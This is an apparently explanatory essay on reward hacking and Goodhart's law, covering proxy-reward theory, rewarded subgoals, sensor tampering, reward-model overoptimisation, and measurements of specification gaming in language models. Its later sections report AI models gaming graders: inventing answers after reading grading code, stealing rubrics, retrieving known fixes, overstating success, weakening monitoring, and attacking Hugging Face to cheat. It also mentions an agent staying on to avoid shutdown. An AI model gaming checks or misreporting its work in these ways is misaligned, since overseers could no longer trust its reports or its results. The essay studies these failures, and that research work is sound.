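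None of this depends on why a state earns reward. Whether a designer rewards a coding agent for reproducing bugs or for passing tests, the reward is a table of numbers, and the theorem compares the rankings that such tables produce. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the idea by keeping the reward fixed and varying the agent's model of the world. It finds that inaccurate models lead to the same kind of reversal, and derives Skalse and colleagues' main theorem as a special case. So anyone who wants to know whether a proxy could ever mislead can safely use the word "proxy" broadly.

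A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never find those policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### The angle between two rewards

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how often the problem occurs. They treated each reward function as a vector, ignored any part that no change of policy could affect, and measured the angle between the true reward and the proxy. An angle of 0 means the two rank all policies identically.

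"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" reports experiments in small artificial environments, including grids, random networks of states and branching trees. The researchers drew pairs of reward functions at random and mixed each pair in different proportions to make ten proxies at various distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward. Of the 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed Goodhart's pattern, in which the true reward first rises and then falls.

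They explain this geometrically. The visit counts that an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path hits a face, it must turn and follow it, and the true reward may fall in the new direction.

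The numbers from the comment thread give a two-dimensional version of this picture. The proxy's gradient points along x, and the gradient of the true utility, x + 2y, points about 63 degrees away from it. Starting from (2, 10), the path moves along x until it reaches the boundary x + y = 20 at (10, 10), and utility rises from 22 to 30. The path then follows the boundary to (20, 0), and utility falls to 20.

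Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training in time. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and true reward, and should stop training once the proxy gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the flat example, that length is 1 and sin θ is about 0.89. The first stretch gains 1 unit of x per unit of distance, so training continues. Along the wall the gain is about 0.71, so training stops at (10, 10), the best point on the path.

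In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule guards against every possible true reward within the angle. If the true utility had been 2x + y, going on to (20, 0) would have raised it from 30 to 40, but a designer who knew only the 63-degree limit would have had to stop anyway. The rule also gives no guarantee if the designer's limit on the angle is too low.

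The 19.3% figure describes random rewards in small environments. People instead reward things that seem useful or seem to indicate success, and there is no reason to expect those rewards to fail at the same rate.

### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose one coding agent earns reward each time it reproduces a bug, and it reproduces the same bug a hundred times without fixing anything. Another earns reward for passing tests and rewrites the tests. Both proxies are hackable, and both may be at the same angle from the true reward. But the first agent's record is accurate, because it did reproduce the bug a hundred times, while the second agent's record is misleading. Locking the test files would stop only the second agent.

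General theories lead to general remedies. Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the set of policies or limiting optimisation, and Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for limiting optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how many bits of information a proxy carries about the true reward. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the number of bits is extremely large, but for any number of bits there is a proxy that does some good if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Such limits work on any kind of proxy, but they also restrict behaviour that the designer would have liked. A designer who knows that the problem is an unlocked test file can fix it more easily by locking the file.

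Some general theories fit one kind of proxy better than another. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes a measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. When ξ is normally distributed, the paper finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law, but with some heavier-tailed distributions, where extreme discrepancies are more common, optimising the measure can do real harm. Any proxy can be written this way, since ξ is just whatever is left over. But treating ξ as random error with a fixed distribution suits a thermometer better than a payment for each reproduced bug, where the discrepancy grows whenever the agent decides to collect another payment. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version that doesn't assume independence, which makes it easier to apply to such cases.

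Lists of failures can also lack a category specifically for rewarded subgoals. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) sorts reward hacking into six categories, such as tampering with the reward mechanism and exploiting bugs in the environment, and none is specific to subgoals. The closest by name is "proxy optimization", which it defines as optimising poorly correlated metrics. But reproducing a bug may correlate very well with fixing it, so a designer who checked only for poor correlation could judge a reward for reproducing bugs to be safe.

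Marklund and colleagues are more careful when they discuss agents that learned to play Atari games from learned reward functions. In the game *Private Eye*, one agent kept moving back and forth beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues infer that the reward function rewarded almost catching the suspect, and say that this is separate from conflating reward and value. Standing beneath the window is a step towards an arrest, but a reward function that rewards a near miss is rewarding something that only looks like an arrest.

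## What goes wrong when a subgoal is rewarded

An agent that has to catch a suspect at a window must first get underneath it. If standing there earns reward, the agent may never make the arrest. Sutton and Barto's textbook warns designers against rewarding subgoals for this reason. Designers often do it anyway because rewards along the way speed up learning. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may try things for a very long time before it gets any reward.

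Marklund and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded for reaching the states a person would value on the way to a goal won't necessarily do the task roughly as a person would. In their main example, a small reward for a subgoal is enough to make the best policy under the proxy reward the worst one under the true reward.

### A mixture of reward and value

Their definition covers proxies that mix reward with value. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling, it is a weighted average of them:

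c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

Here r is the true reward of each state, V is the state's value to an agent that acts optimally, and β is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1. The proxy is almost the true reward when β is close to 0, but when β reaches 1 it rewards the agent only for being in states with high V. The formula includes the constants c > 0 and k because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best.

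The agents in this theory run forever, so Marklund and colleagues compare policies by their average reward per step. The value of a state is then how much more total reward an optimal agent collects by starting there than it would by earning the long-run average at every step.

### Three states

The example has three states, and the agent can choose to move or stay:

- The common state pays 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with probability ε at each step.
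- The middle state pays −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the final state.
- The final state pays M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The middle state is a subgoal. It costs something to be there, and its only use is that it leads to the final state.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the middle state and one in the final state. Each cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Staying in the common state averages 0 per step, and staying in the middle state averages −1, the lowest average possible.

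Now let the proxy pay x in the middle state and the true reward everywhere else. Moving averages (x + 20)/102 per step, while staying in the middle averages x. Staying is better under the proxy when

x > (x + 20)/102

101x > 20

x > 0.198

For other numbers, a cycle lasts 1/ε + 2 steps, and the same steps give

x > εM/(1 + ε)

A proxy that replaced the middle state's penalty with a reward of 0 would still produce the intended policy. A proxy that gave a reward of 0.2 there, a hundredth of the final state's reward, would make the agent stay in the middle state for good, because it could collect that reward repeatedly without going further. This would happen even though every route to the final state passes through the middle one. The agent would then do worse than one that never left the common state.

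To express this as a degree of conflation, we first set the value of the common state to 0. An agent that starts in the middle state skips an average wait of 100 steps. The average reward per step is about 0.186, so the middle state is worth about 18.63. The final state is worth about 19.81, which is its reward of 20 minus the average reward for the one step it takes. The true rewards of the middle and final states differ by 21, but their values differ by just over 1. Mixing these values into the reward makes staying optimal once β exceeds about 0.061. A proxy that is 93% true reward and 7% value therefore leads to the worst possible outcome.

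Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy has an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses cautious bounds, with ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². When β is 0.1, this bound puts M above 900, although the calculation above shows that 20 is enough when ε is 0.01.

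The error in the proxy is also small when measured as an angle, the measure Karwowski and colleagues used. Over the three states, the true reward and a proxy that gives 0.2 in the middle state are only about 3 degrees apart. Even the intended policy spends only one step in 102 in the final state, so the achievable visit frequencies form a very flat triangle. The triangle's long upper edge runs from the intended policy to the policy of staying in the middle state. The true reward is almost at right angles to this edge, so tilting the reward slightly is enough to change which of the two policies scores higher.

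### When a small payment is enough

Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment this sensitive. First, some states have high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Second, other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

The harm in this example depends on three of its features. If ε is 1, the agent leaves the common state at once and can collect 20 every three steps, so staying in the middle state is worthwhile only if the payment there exceeds 10. If ε remains 0.01 but the agent can't stay in the middle state, a payment of any size is harmless, because the agent must complete the whole cycle to collect it again. The true reward of the middle state determines how much harm staying there does. If it were 0.1 instead of −1, an agent that stayed would lose less than 0.1 per step compared with the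 intended policy.

Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in many environments with both features, but leave a general theorem to future work. They also say that their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. In slides for a talk, they say informally that slight conflation can cause significant misalignment when subgoals are easy to return to and true reward is sparse. This reads like a general law, but they have proved only that the failure occurs in one small environment. It is reasonable to cite the theorem as proof that a small reward for a subgoal can be disastrous, but not as evidence of how often this happens.

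### How human choices turn value into reward

A designer can reward subgoals without meaning to. Many systems learn their reward function from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the usual method assumes that people tend to choose the clip that contains more reward. Van Roy gives a simple case where this assumption fails. A robot moves around a grid with treasure in one corner and no reward on any other square. People would probably prefer a clip in which the robot is heading towards the treasure to one in which it isn't, even if both clips stop short of it and so contain no reward.

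Marklund and colleagues model such a person as scoring a clip by the reward collected in it plus the value of the state where it ends. The higher a clip's score compared with the other's, the more likely the person is to choose it. Theorem 2 is about what the usual method learns from these choices. Suppose that two clips start in the same state s and last one step, with one ending in state a and the other in state b. The person compares

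r(s) + V(a) with r(s) + V(b)

The r(s) terms cancel, so the choices depend on V(a) − V(b). The learner models the choices as depending on reward alone, so it treats this difference as r̂(a) − r̂(b). With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This is conflation with β = 1. Unlike Theorem 1, the result holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions, though it depends on this model of how people choose.

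Theorem 3 puts the learned reward back into the three-state example. The agent now gets 18.63 for each step in the middle state, while going round the cycle averages about 0.38. It stays in the middle for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

When ε is 0.01, an M of 1.02 is enough. With longer clips, the learned reward also includes some of the true reward, because the steps within each clip count. Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment still follows, but Theorem 3 covers only one-step comparisons.

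People who train agents by praise and punishment can create a similar problem. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Mark Ho and others, which found that people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one available, rather than its immediate reward. A learner that treated this feedback as reward could have an incentive to remain in worthless states. For example, if a teacher praises each step towards a door and says nothing when the learner steps back, the learner can earn endless praise by stepping back and forth.

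### Rewarding actions instead of places

Feedback about the quality of actions need not be harmful if the penalties for bad actions are large enough. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied a reward of this kind. The optimal advantage of an action a in state s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. An agent that receives the advantage as its reward gets nothing for good moves and pays for each mistake, so it can't profit from going round in circles.

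Knox and colleagues prove that the optimal policies under this reward are the same as under the true reward. No action ever pays more than 0, so no total can exceed 0, and an agent that always picks the best action gets exactly 0. (The same reward results from potential-based shaping, which pays for changes in a score attached to states, when that score is the true value.)

The same idea works in the three-state example. An agent that stays in the middle state loses 1 per step and also forgoes the 0.19 that it could have averaged, so its advantage is −1.19. The table compares the average payment per step under four reward functions, with M = 20 and ε = 0.01:

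| Policy | True reward | Proxy paying 0.2 in the middle | Value as reward | Advantage as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.19 | 0.198 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1 | 0.200 | 18.63 | −1.19 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |

Knox and colleagues think that people's choices between clips are closer to judgements of advantage than to sums of reward. In one of their examples, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its destination. Two clips, each two steps long, both total −2, but one follows the best route and the other falls 4 short of what the agent could have achieved. Most people would presumably prefer the first. An algorithm that models people's choices as comparisons of total reward will then learn an approximation of the advantage and incorrectly treat it as reward.

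When both clips start in the same state and chance plays no part, Marklund and colleagues' model of human choice and Knox and colleagues' model both rank the clips by the reward collected plus the value of the final state. The results differ because Marklund and colleagues' learner has to assign rewards to states, whereas Knox and colleagues' learner can assign them to actions. So whether people's choices produce an agent that stalls may depend partly on whether the reward model takes the agent's actions into account.

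The guarantee holds only for the exact advantage, and a learned approximation can be too high or too low by the same amount at every step. This doesn't change which of two equally long clips scores higher, so the error can't be detected from choices between them. But the error can change whether the agent ever finishes. In the task where each step costs 1, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step back has −2. If every learned score is 1.5 too high, going forward and back earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. If every loop has a negative total instead, the agent will look for a way to end the task, even when the true reward favours carrying on.

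Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 very small grids. They compared an agent that treated the learned scores as reward and maximised their total with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs. Their hypothesis correctly predicted the better agent in 73 of these, based on whether the most profitable loop had a positive or negative total and whether the true task was worth ending.

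Marklund and colleagues summarise this work by saying that agents trained on an approximate advantage fared poorly. Knox and colleagues judge their own results less harshly, calling the mistake "surprisingly less harmful" than it looks, as long as the training clips also show what happens after a task ends, with a reward of 0 for each further step. These extra steps bring the scores closer to the right level but don't fully correct them. Agents also learned faster from the approximate advantage than from the true reward, which may help explain why the usual method works as well as it does. But Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing often remains.

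### The bicycle, the boat and the ladder

The best-known cases of rewarded subgoals come from simulations and games. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride to a goal. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent was rewarded for moving closer to the goal rather than for reaching it, and learned to circle the goal at varying distances. Circling yields a net reward only if the penalty for riding away is smaller than the reward for riding closer. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer and no penalty for riding away. A loop whose distance from the goal varies between 10 and 15 metres then yields 5 per lap. With a penalty of 1 per metre for riding away, the same lap would yield nothing.

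OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

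Whether the boat's targets were subgoals is debatable. Marklund and colleagues treat them as subgoals, and *Specification gaming*, published by DeepMind (2020), calls the points a shaping reward, meaning a reward for progress towards solving a task. But OpenAI used the game's own score rather than designing points to encourage progress, and assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. It was therefore treating the score as a measurement. Reaching a target's location can bring the boat closer to the finish, but knocking the target over doesn't. The bicycle is a clearer example of a rewarded subgoal.

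The ladder comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. A reward model learned from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In one experiment, the researchers froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the predicted reward rose sharply while the agent's actual score plummeted.

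In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues see this as a real instance of their three-state example. The top rung has high value because the key comes next, and the agent can stay there indefinitely but complete the level only once. A video of the agent shows high predicted reward as it climbs, which supports this interpretation.

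The case is weaker evidence for the theory about human choices. Van Roy, who credits the experiment to an earlier paper, writes in lecture notes that people made the choices, but the frozen reward models seem to have come from runs in which a program chose between clips by game score. Such a program picks the clip with more points, regardless of closeness to the key. Ibarz and colleagues instead suggest that the reward models got the timing of rewards slightly wrong. A reward model learns which clip was better without learning which moment earned the points, so it may also reward the moments just before. Reaching the top of the ladder would then be rewarded even if no choice was based on points that might come later.

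The runs with human judges are more relevant to the theory. The judges were contractors told to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Hitting the ball is a subgoal, and the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted.

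Rewarding promising steps doesn't always backfire. In *Beamrider*, agents trained on human choices did better than those trained on the program's choices, probably because the judges were rewarding useful steps. Labelling errors also contributed to some of the poor results in other games. The judges mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the comparisons, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

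### Why a near miss is a different fault

Marklund and colleagues attribute the agent's pacing beneath the window in *Private Eye* to conflation, but not its missed jumps at the suspect. Their definition explains the difference, though they don't spell it out. Standing beneath the window has high value because an arrest can follow. A missed jump adds no value because it leaves the agent no closer to an arrest. A proxy made up of true reward and true value would therefore reward a miss no more than waiting under the window. If the reward model does reward a miss more, it is probably treating a near miss as a catch.

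The two faults need different corrections. The reward model needs more examples of failed jumps to learn to give them no reward. Those examples wouldn't stop the agent from pacing beneath the window, because the model correctly identifies this as a good place to be, and its only error is to reward the agent for being there. Both faults could still have started with the timing problem that Ibarz and colleagues describe, since a successful catch comes just after both standing under the window and jumping.

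### Stalling, looping, hoarding and never finishing

How the agent fails depends on how it can collect the reward again. If it is rewarded for as long as it remains in a state, it stalls, like the agent on the ladder. If it is rewarded only when it arrives, it loops, leaving and coming back, like the bicycle. If the subgoal is something that can accumulate, it hoards. For example, a maintenance agent rewarded for the money in its repair budget, because money pays for repairs, would have a reason to leave the budget unspent while the building deteriorates.

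In each case the agent may never finish, because finishing would end the reward. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. One standard treatment exposes patients to thoughts that trigger a compulsion, such as hand-washing, and asks them to resist the compulsion for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. A reward function learned from choices between therapists' transcripts would probably reward the short periods of resistance, which are a step towards recovery. But a cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the reward stops. The best policy under the proxy might be to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

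Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-meaning company would notice this and fix it, but they worry that the AI therapist would then pursue another subgoal and need another fix. They argue similarly that an agent rewarded for steps towards shutting down could have a reason to stay on.

These failures can be hard to notice early because the agent begins by doing the right things. A good player of *Montezuma's Revenge* also climbs the ladder, so a clip that ends on the top rung shows competent play. The failure becomes visible only when the agent doesn't take the next step. An agent can also stall because the rest of the task is too hard for it, and the boat example shows that looping doesn't always mean a subgoal is the cause. Difficulty is a less likely explanation if the agent used to finish the task but finishes it less often as its proxy reward rises.

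## What goes wrong when a measurement is rewarded

An agent rewarded for a measurement may not have to do any of the task, whereas one rewarded for a subgoal has to do at least part of it. Designers choose a measurement because it normally rises when someone achieves the goal. But training reinforces whatever raises the measurement, and some actions raise it without achieving the goal.

### A sensor in the three-state example

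A small change to the example from Marklund and colleagues shows how this works. With the same illustrative numbers as before, the agent leaves the common state with probability 0.01 per step and receives a reward of 20 each time it gets through the middle state to the final one. Now suppose the designer can't observe the final state and installs a sensor to detect it. The proxy reward is 20 on each step when the sensor reads "final state reached" and 0 otherwise. The agent can also take a new action in the common state that sets off the sensor without moving the agent.

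The intended policy reaches the final state once every 102 steps on average, so it earns a proxy reward of 20/102 ≈ 0.196 per step. Setting off the sensor earns 20 per step, about a hundred times as much. The agent then never leaves the common state, so it never visits the subgoal and its average true reward is 0.

An agent that stalls in the middle state has at least done part of the task. Its true average reward is lower, at −1 per step, but only because the middle state happens to carry a penalty. The two failures respond differently to changes in the reward. When a reward of 0.2 makes the agent stall in the middle state, raising the final state's reward from 20 to 21 gets it moving again. Raising the reward tied to the sensor doesn't stop tampering, because tampering and honest work earn the same reward and the returns to both rise in proportion. Making the task easier doesn't stop tampering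 either. Even if the agent could leave the common state at once, the intended policy would earn 20 every three steps, or 6.67 per step, a third of what tampering earns.

A lock on the sensor would have to stop more than 99% of tampering attempts to make the intended policy the better choice. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, tampering earns an average of 20q per step, which is more than the intended policy earns whenever q is above 1/102. With a lock that stopped 95% of attempts, tampering would still earn about five times as much reward as doing the task.

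The agent is also likely to discover the trick early, because it starts in the common state, where the trick earns a reward immediately. Doing the task takes about 100 steps to earn the first reward. Until the agent discovers the trick, the sensor seems faultless, since every "final state reached" reading in the logs is correct.

There are many ways for a language model to get a good reading without achieving the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts these exploits into four levels. A model can add features that raters tend to like, such as length or flattery; guess an answer and make up the reasoning; exploit the blind spots of whatever judges it; or alter the tests, logs and tools that people use to check its work. Setting off the sensor is an exploit of the last kind. The paper limits the feature level to traits that "lack a causal connection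 to true task success", which excludes subgoals by definition.

### When the proxy correlates with the goal

A strong correlation between proxy and goal does not rule out this kind of failure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic and blood glucose control, and in the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine proxy rewards and trained agents of varying capability on them. Under five of the nine, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of these cases the true reward dropped suddenly at some capability threshold.

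In one traffic simulation, a learned policy controls a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic study, the true reward is for short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the cars on the highway never had to slow down for it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 cars are travelling on the highway at 30 metres per second, and that all 21 would travel at 28 if the car merged. The average speed is then 28 if the car merges and (20 × 30 + 0)/21 ≈ 28.6 if it stays on the ramp, so stopping the car raises the average even though its driver never completes the commute.

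Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy, early in training and again when the proxy reward peaked. They found reward hacking even where the correlation was strongly positive. The correlation was lower after training but still high, and it was negative in only one of the environments they tested, the merging example.

Proxy reward can correlate with true reward even when hacking occurs, because the correlation compares runs of a single policy, while hacking makes one policy worse than another. Suppose an early policy's true reward varies between 8 and 12 from run to run, and a later policy's varies between 3 and 7. Under each policy, the runs with more proxy reward may also have more true reward, but every run of the later policy still has less true reward than any run of the early one.

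Correlation was somewhat informative, since the most highly correlated pairs of rewards showed no hacking and the negatively correlated ones showed the most. Only two of the five failed proxies clearly involve a measurement: average speed and speed recorded only near the merge, which both measure commuting time. Another gave too little weight to the penalty for changing lanes, and the COVID proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. The overall count is therefore evidence about misspecified rewards in general.

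### Over-optimised reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also from 2022, studied the problem in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

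The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The alternative was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gold scores fitted these formulas:

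Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly it wears off. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted on noise, but the gold score would keep rising instead of falling. So either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy is wrong in a more systematic way. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model, so the fall there must come from rare answers that the proxy greatly overrates, which are more likely to turn up when n is large. Reinforcement learning can also teach the model to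 produce such answers regularly.

Larger reward models and more training data both improved gold scores. Unlike the traffic agents, larger language models didn't over-optimise more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The gold model is a substitute for human judgement, so these effects might differ in size with human judges.

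### How often language models game their scores

More recent work measures how often language models do this once they are in use. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users or developers didn't intend. In a data-entry setting, one of the files that should describe a task is empty, and the model learns that the grading code checks only whether every answer is present and correctly formatted. The model counts as gaming if it makes up an answer without mentioning the problem. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code and then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

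In another setting, the model handles customer service and should send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The gaming rate is the rate at which it leaves out the link for hostile customers minus the rate for friendly ones. The model gives no false answer and every rating that arrives is genuine, but the average is misleading because the model has influenced who gives one. In the coding settings, one test expects a wrong output, and the model games the task if it submits code that passes every test when it could have declined.

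Every frontier model tested gamed at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made one model by using reinforcement learning to train the other to reason. The reasoning model's rate was between 32% and 170% higher than its partner's. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

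Some of that increase may reflect greater ability, because the weaker models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw, or letting it give up, reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it. None of the models was being trained during these tests, so the results show habits they already had.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gathers figures from several organisations, including METR, the coding-tool company Cursor and the research organisation Transluce. They are percentages of different things, so they can't be ranked against each other:

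| Organisation and date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2025 | Attempts with reward hacking, under five wordings of the prompt | 70–95% |
| METR, February–March 2026 | Attempts in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark | about 80% |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Successful fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
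| Transluce, August 2026 | Transcripts of real coding sessions with severe misbehaviour | nearly 2% |

In METR's 2025 test, the model attempted to hack the task 80% of the time with the original prompt, counting both successful and failed attempts. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests small samples, so the differences between wordings may not mean much. But none of the wordings came close to stopping the behaviour. In the MirrorCode tests, the model tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

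Cursor's figure comes from a model that audited 731 runs. Whether retrieving a known fix counts as a failure depends on whose goal we consider. A maintainer who wants a bug fixed may be happy with a fix the agent found online, but a benchmark's designer wants to know whether the agent can work out a fix itself, and for that purpose the passing result is misleading.

Transluce counted how often models in real use overstated their success or tried to weaken monitoring or review. Its figure in the table covers only flagrant or highly consequential cases, and Rogero describes the overall rates as high. Evaluators tend to choose difficult tasks, and Rogero notes that models may cheat more severely when stuck, so a benchmark rate of 80% is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user will see.

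The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark paper ImpossibleBench reports the same, except for Claude models, while another, SpecBench, reports less hacking in more capable models. The evidence is clearer that models look for more roundabout ways to cheat when people block the easy ones. When Qwen's developers blocked certain GitHub commands, their agents tried others. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

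### When the reward covers only part of the goal

Rewarding one component can do harm even when every measurement of it is correct. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a state of the world as a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. True utility depends on all the features, but the designer's proxy includes only some of them. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and raising a feature above that level uses up limited resources. They proved that if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest level in that state.

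To prove this, suppose the proxy is at its maximum while some feature it leaves out is above its lowest level. Lowering that feature slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Using them on a feature the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so it can't have been at its maximum.

The limit on resources explains the loss in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with neither able to fall below 0. True utility is x + y, and resources limit the choice to

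2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best available state has x = y = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Maximising x alone gives x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25.

When happiness and beauty are both 3, some resources are still unused, so happiness can rise to log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 without any loss of beauty. This raises the total from 6 to 6.58. After that, each small gain in happiness (x) reduces beauty (y) by 2^x/2^y times as much. This ratio grows from 1.5 to 19, so the total falls to 4.25.

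Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the damage has no limit: for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, nobody can keep sacrificing one feature forever and stay above that level. The example satisfies this condition. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of 0, maximising happiness would bring the total to about −5.7. If beauty could fall to −100, the total would be about −95.7.

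Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it shows that the damage would be severe if the missing features could fall far enough, but not that they can. If each feature starts at 2 and cannot fall below 0, maximising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. Squeezing x + y into the range between 0 and 1 would not change the ranking of states, so someone who started with 3 of each and maximised happiness would still end up worse off.

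In its place, Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some missing feature is currently above its lowest level, and every feasible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present state. Maximising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now. Starting at 3 of each meets this condition, because no state without beauty has a total above 4.25. Starting at 2 of each doesn't. Maximising happiness from there ends about 2.4 units below the best available state, but is still better than doing nothing.

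Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it explicitly includes the claim that losing the missing feature would be worse than the status quo. It is still useful to check before rewarding part of a goal. The results describe where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there, and they depend on every feature competing for resources. A coding agent rewarded only for working fixes would neglect readable code if readability took effort away from the fixes, but it might write readable code anyway if that made the fixes easier to get right.

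The theorem about missing features also covers some measurements. Neth points out that the proof doesn't require true utility to depend on the rewarded feature. If someone cares only about x and rewards only y, and the two compete for resources, x still falls to its lowest level. But maximising a mere measurement may leave people with nothing they want, rather than the 4.25 units of something they want that remain when the rewarded feature is a component of true utility.

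### Ten cases from DeepMind's list

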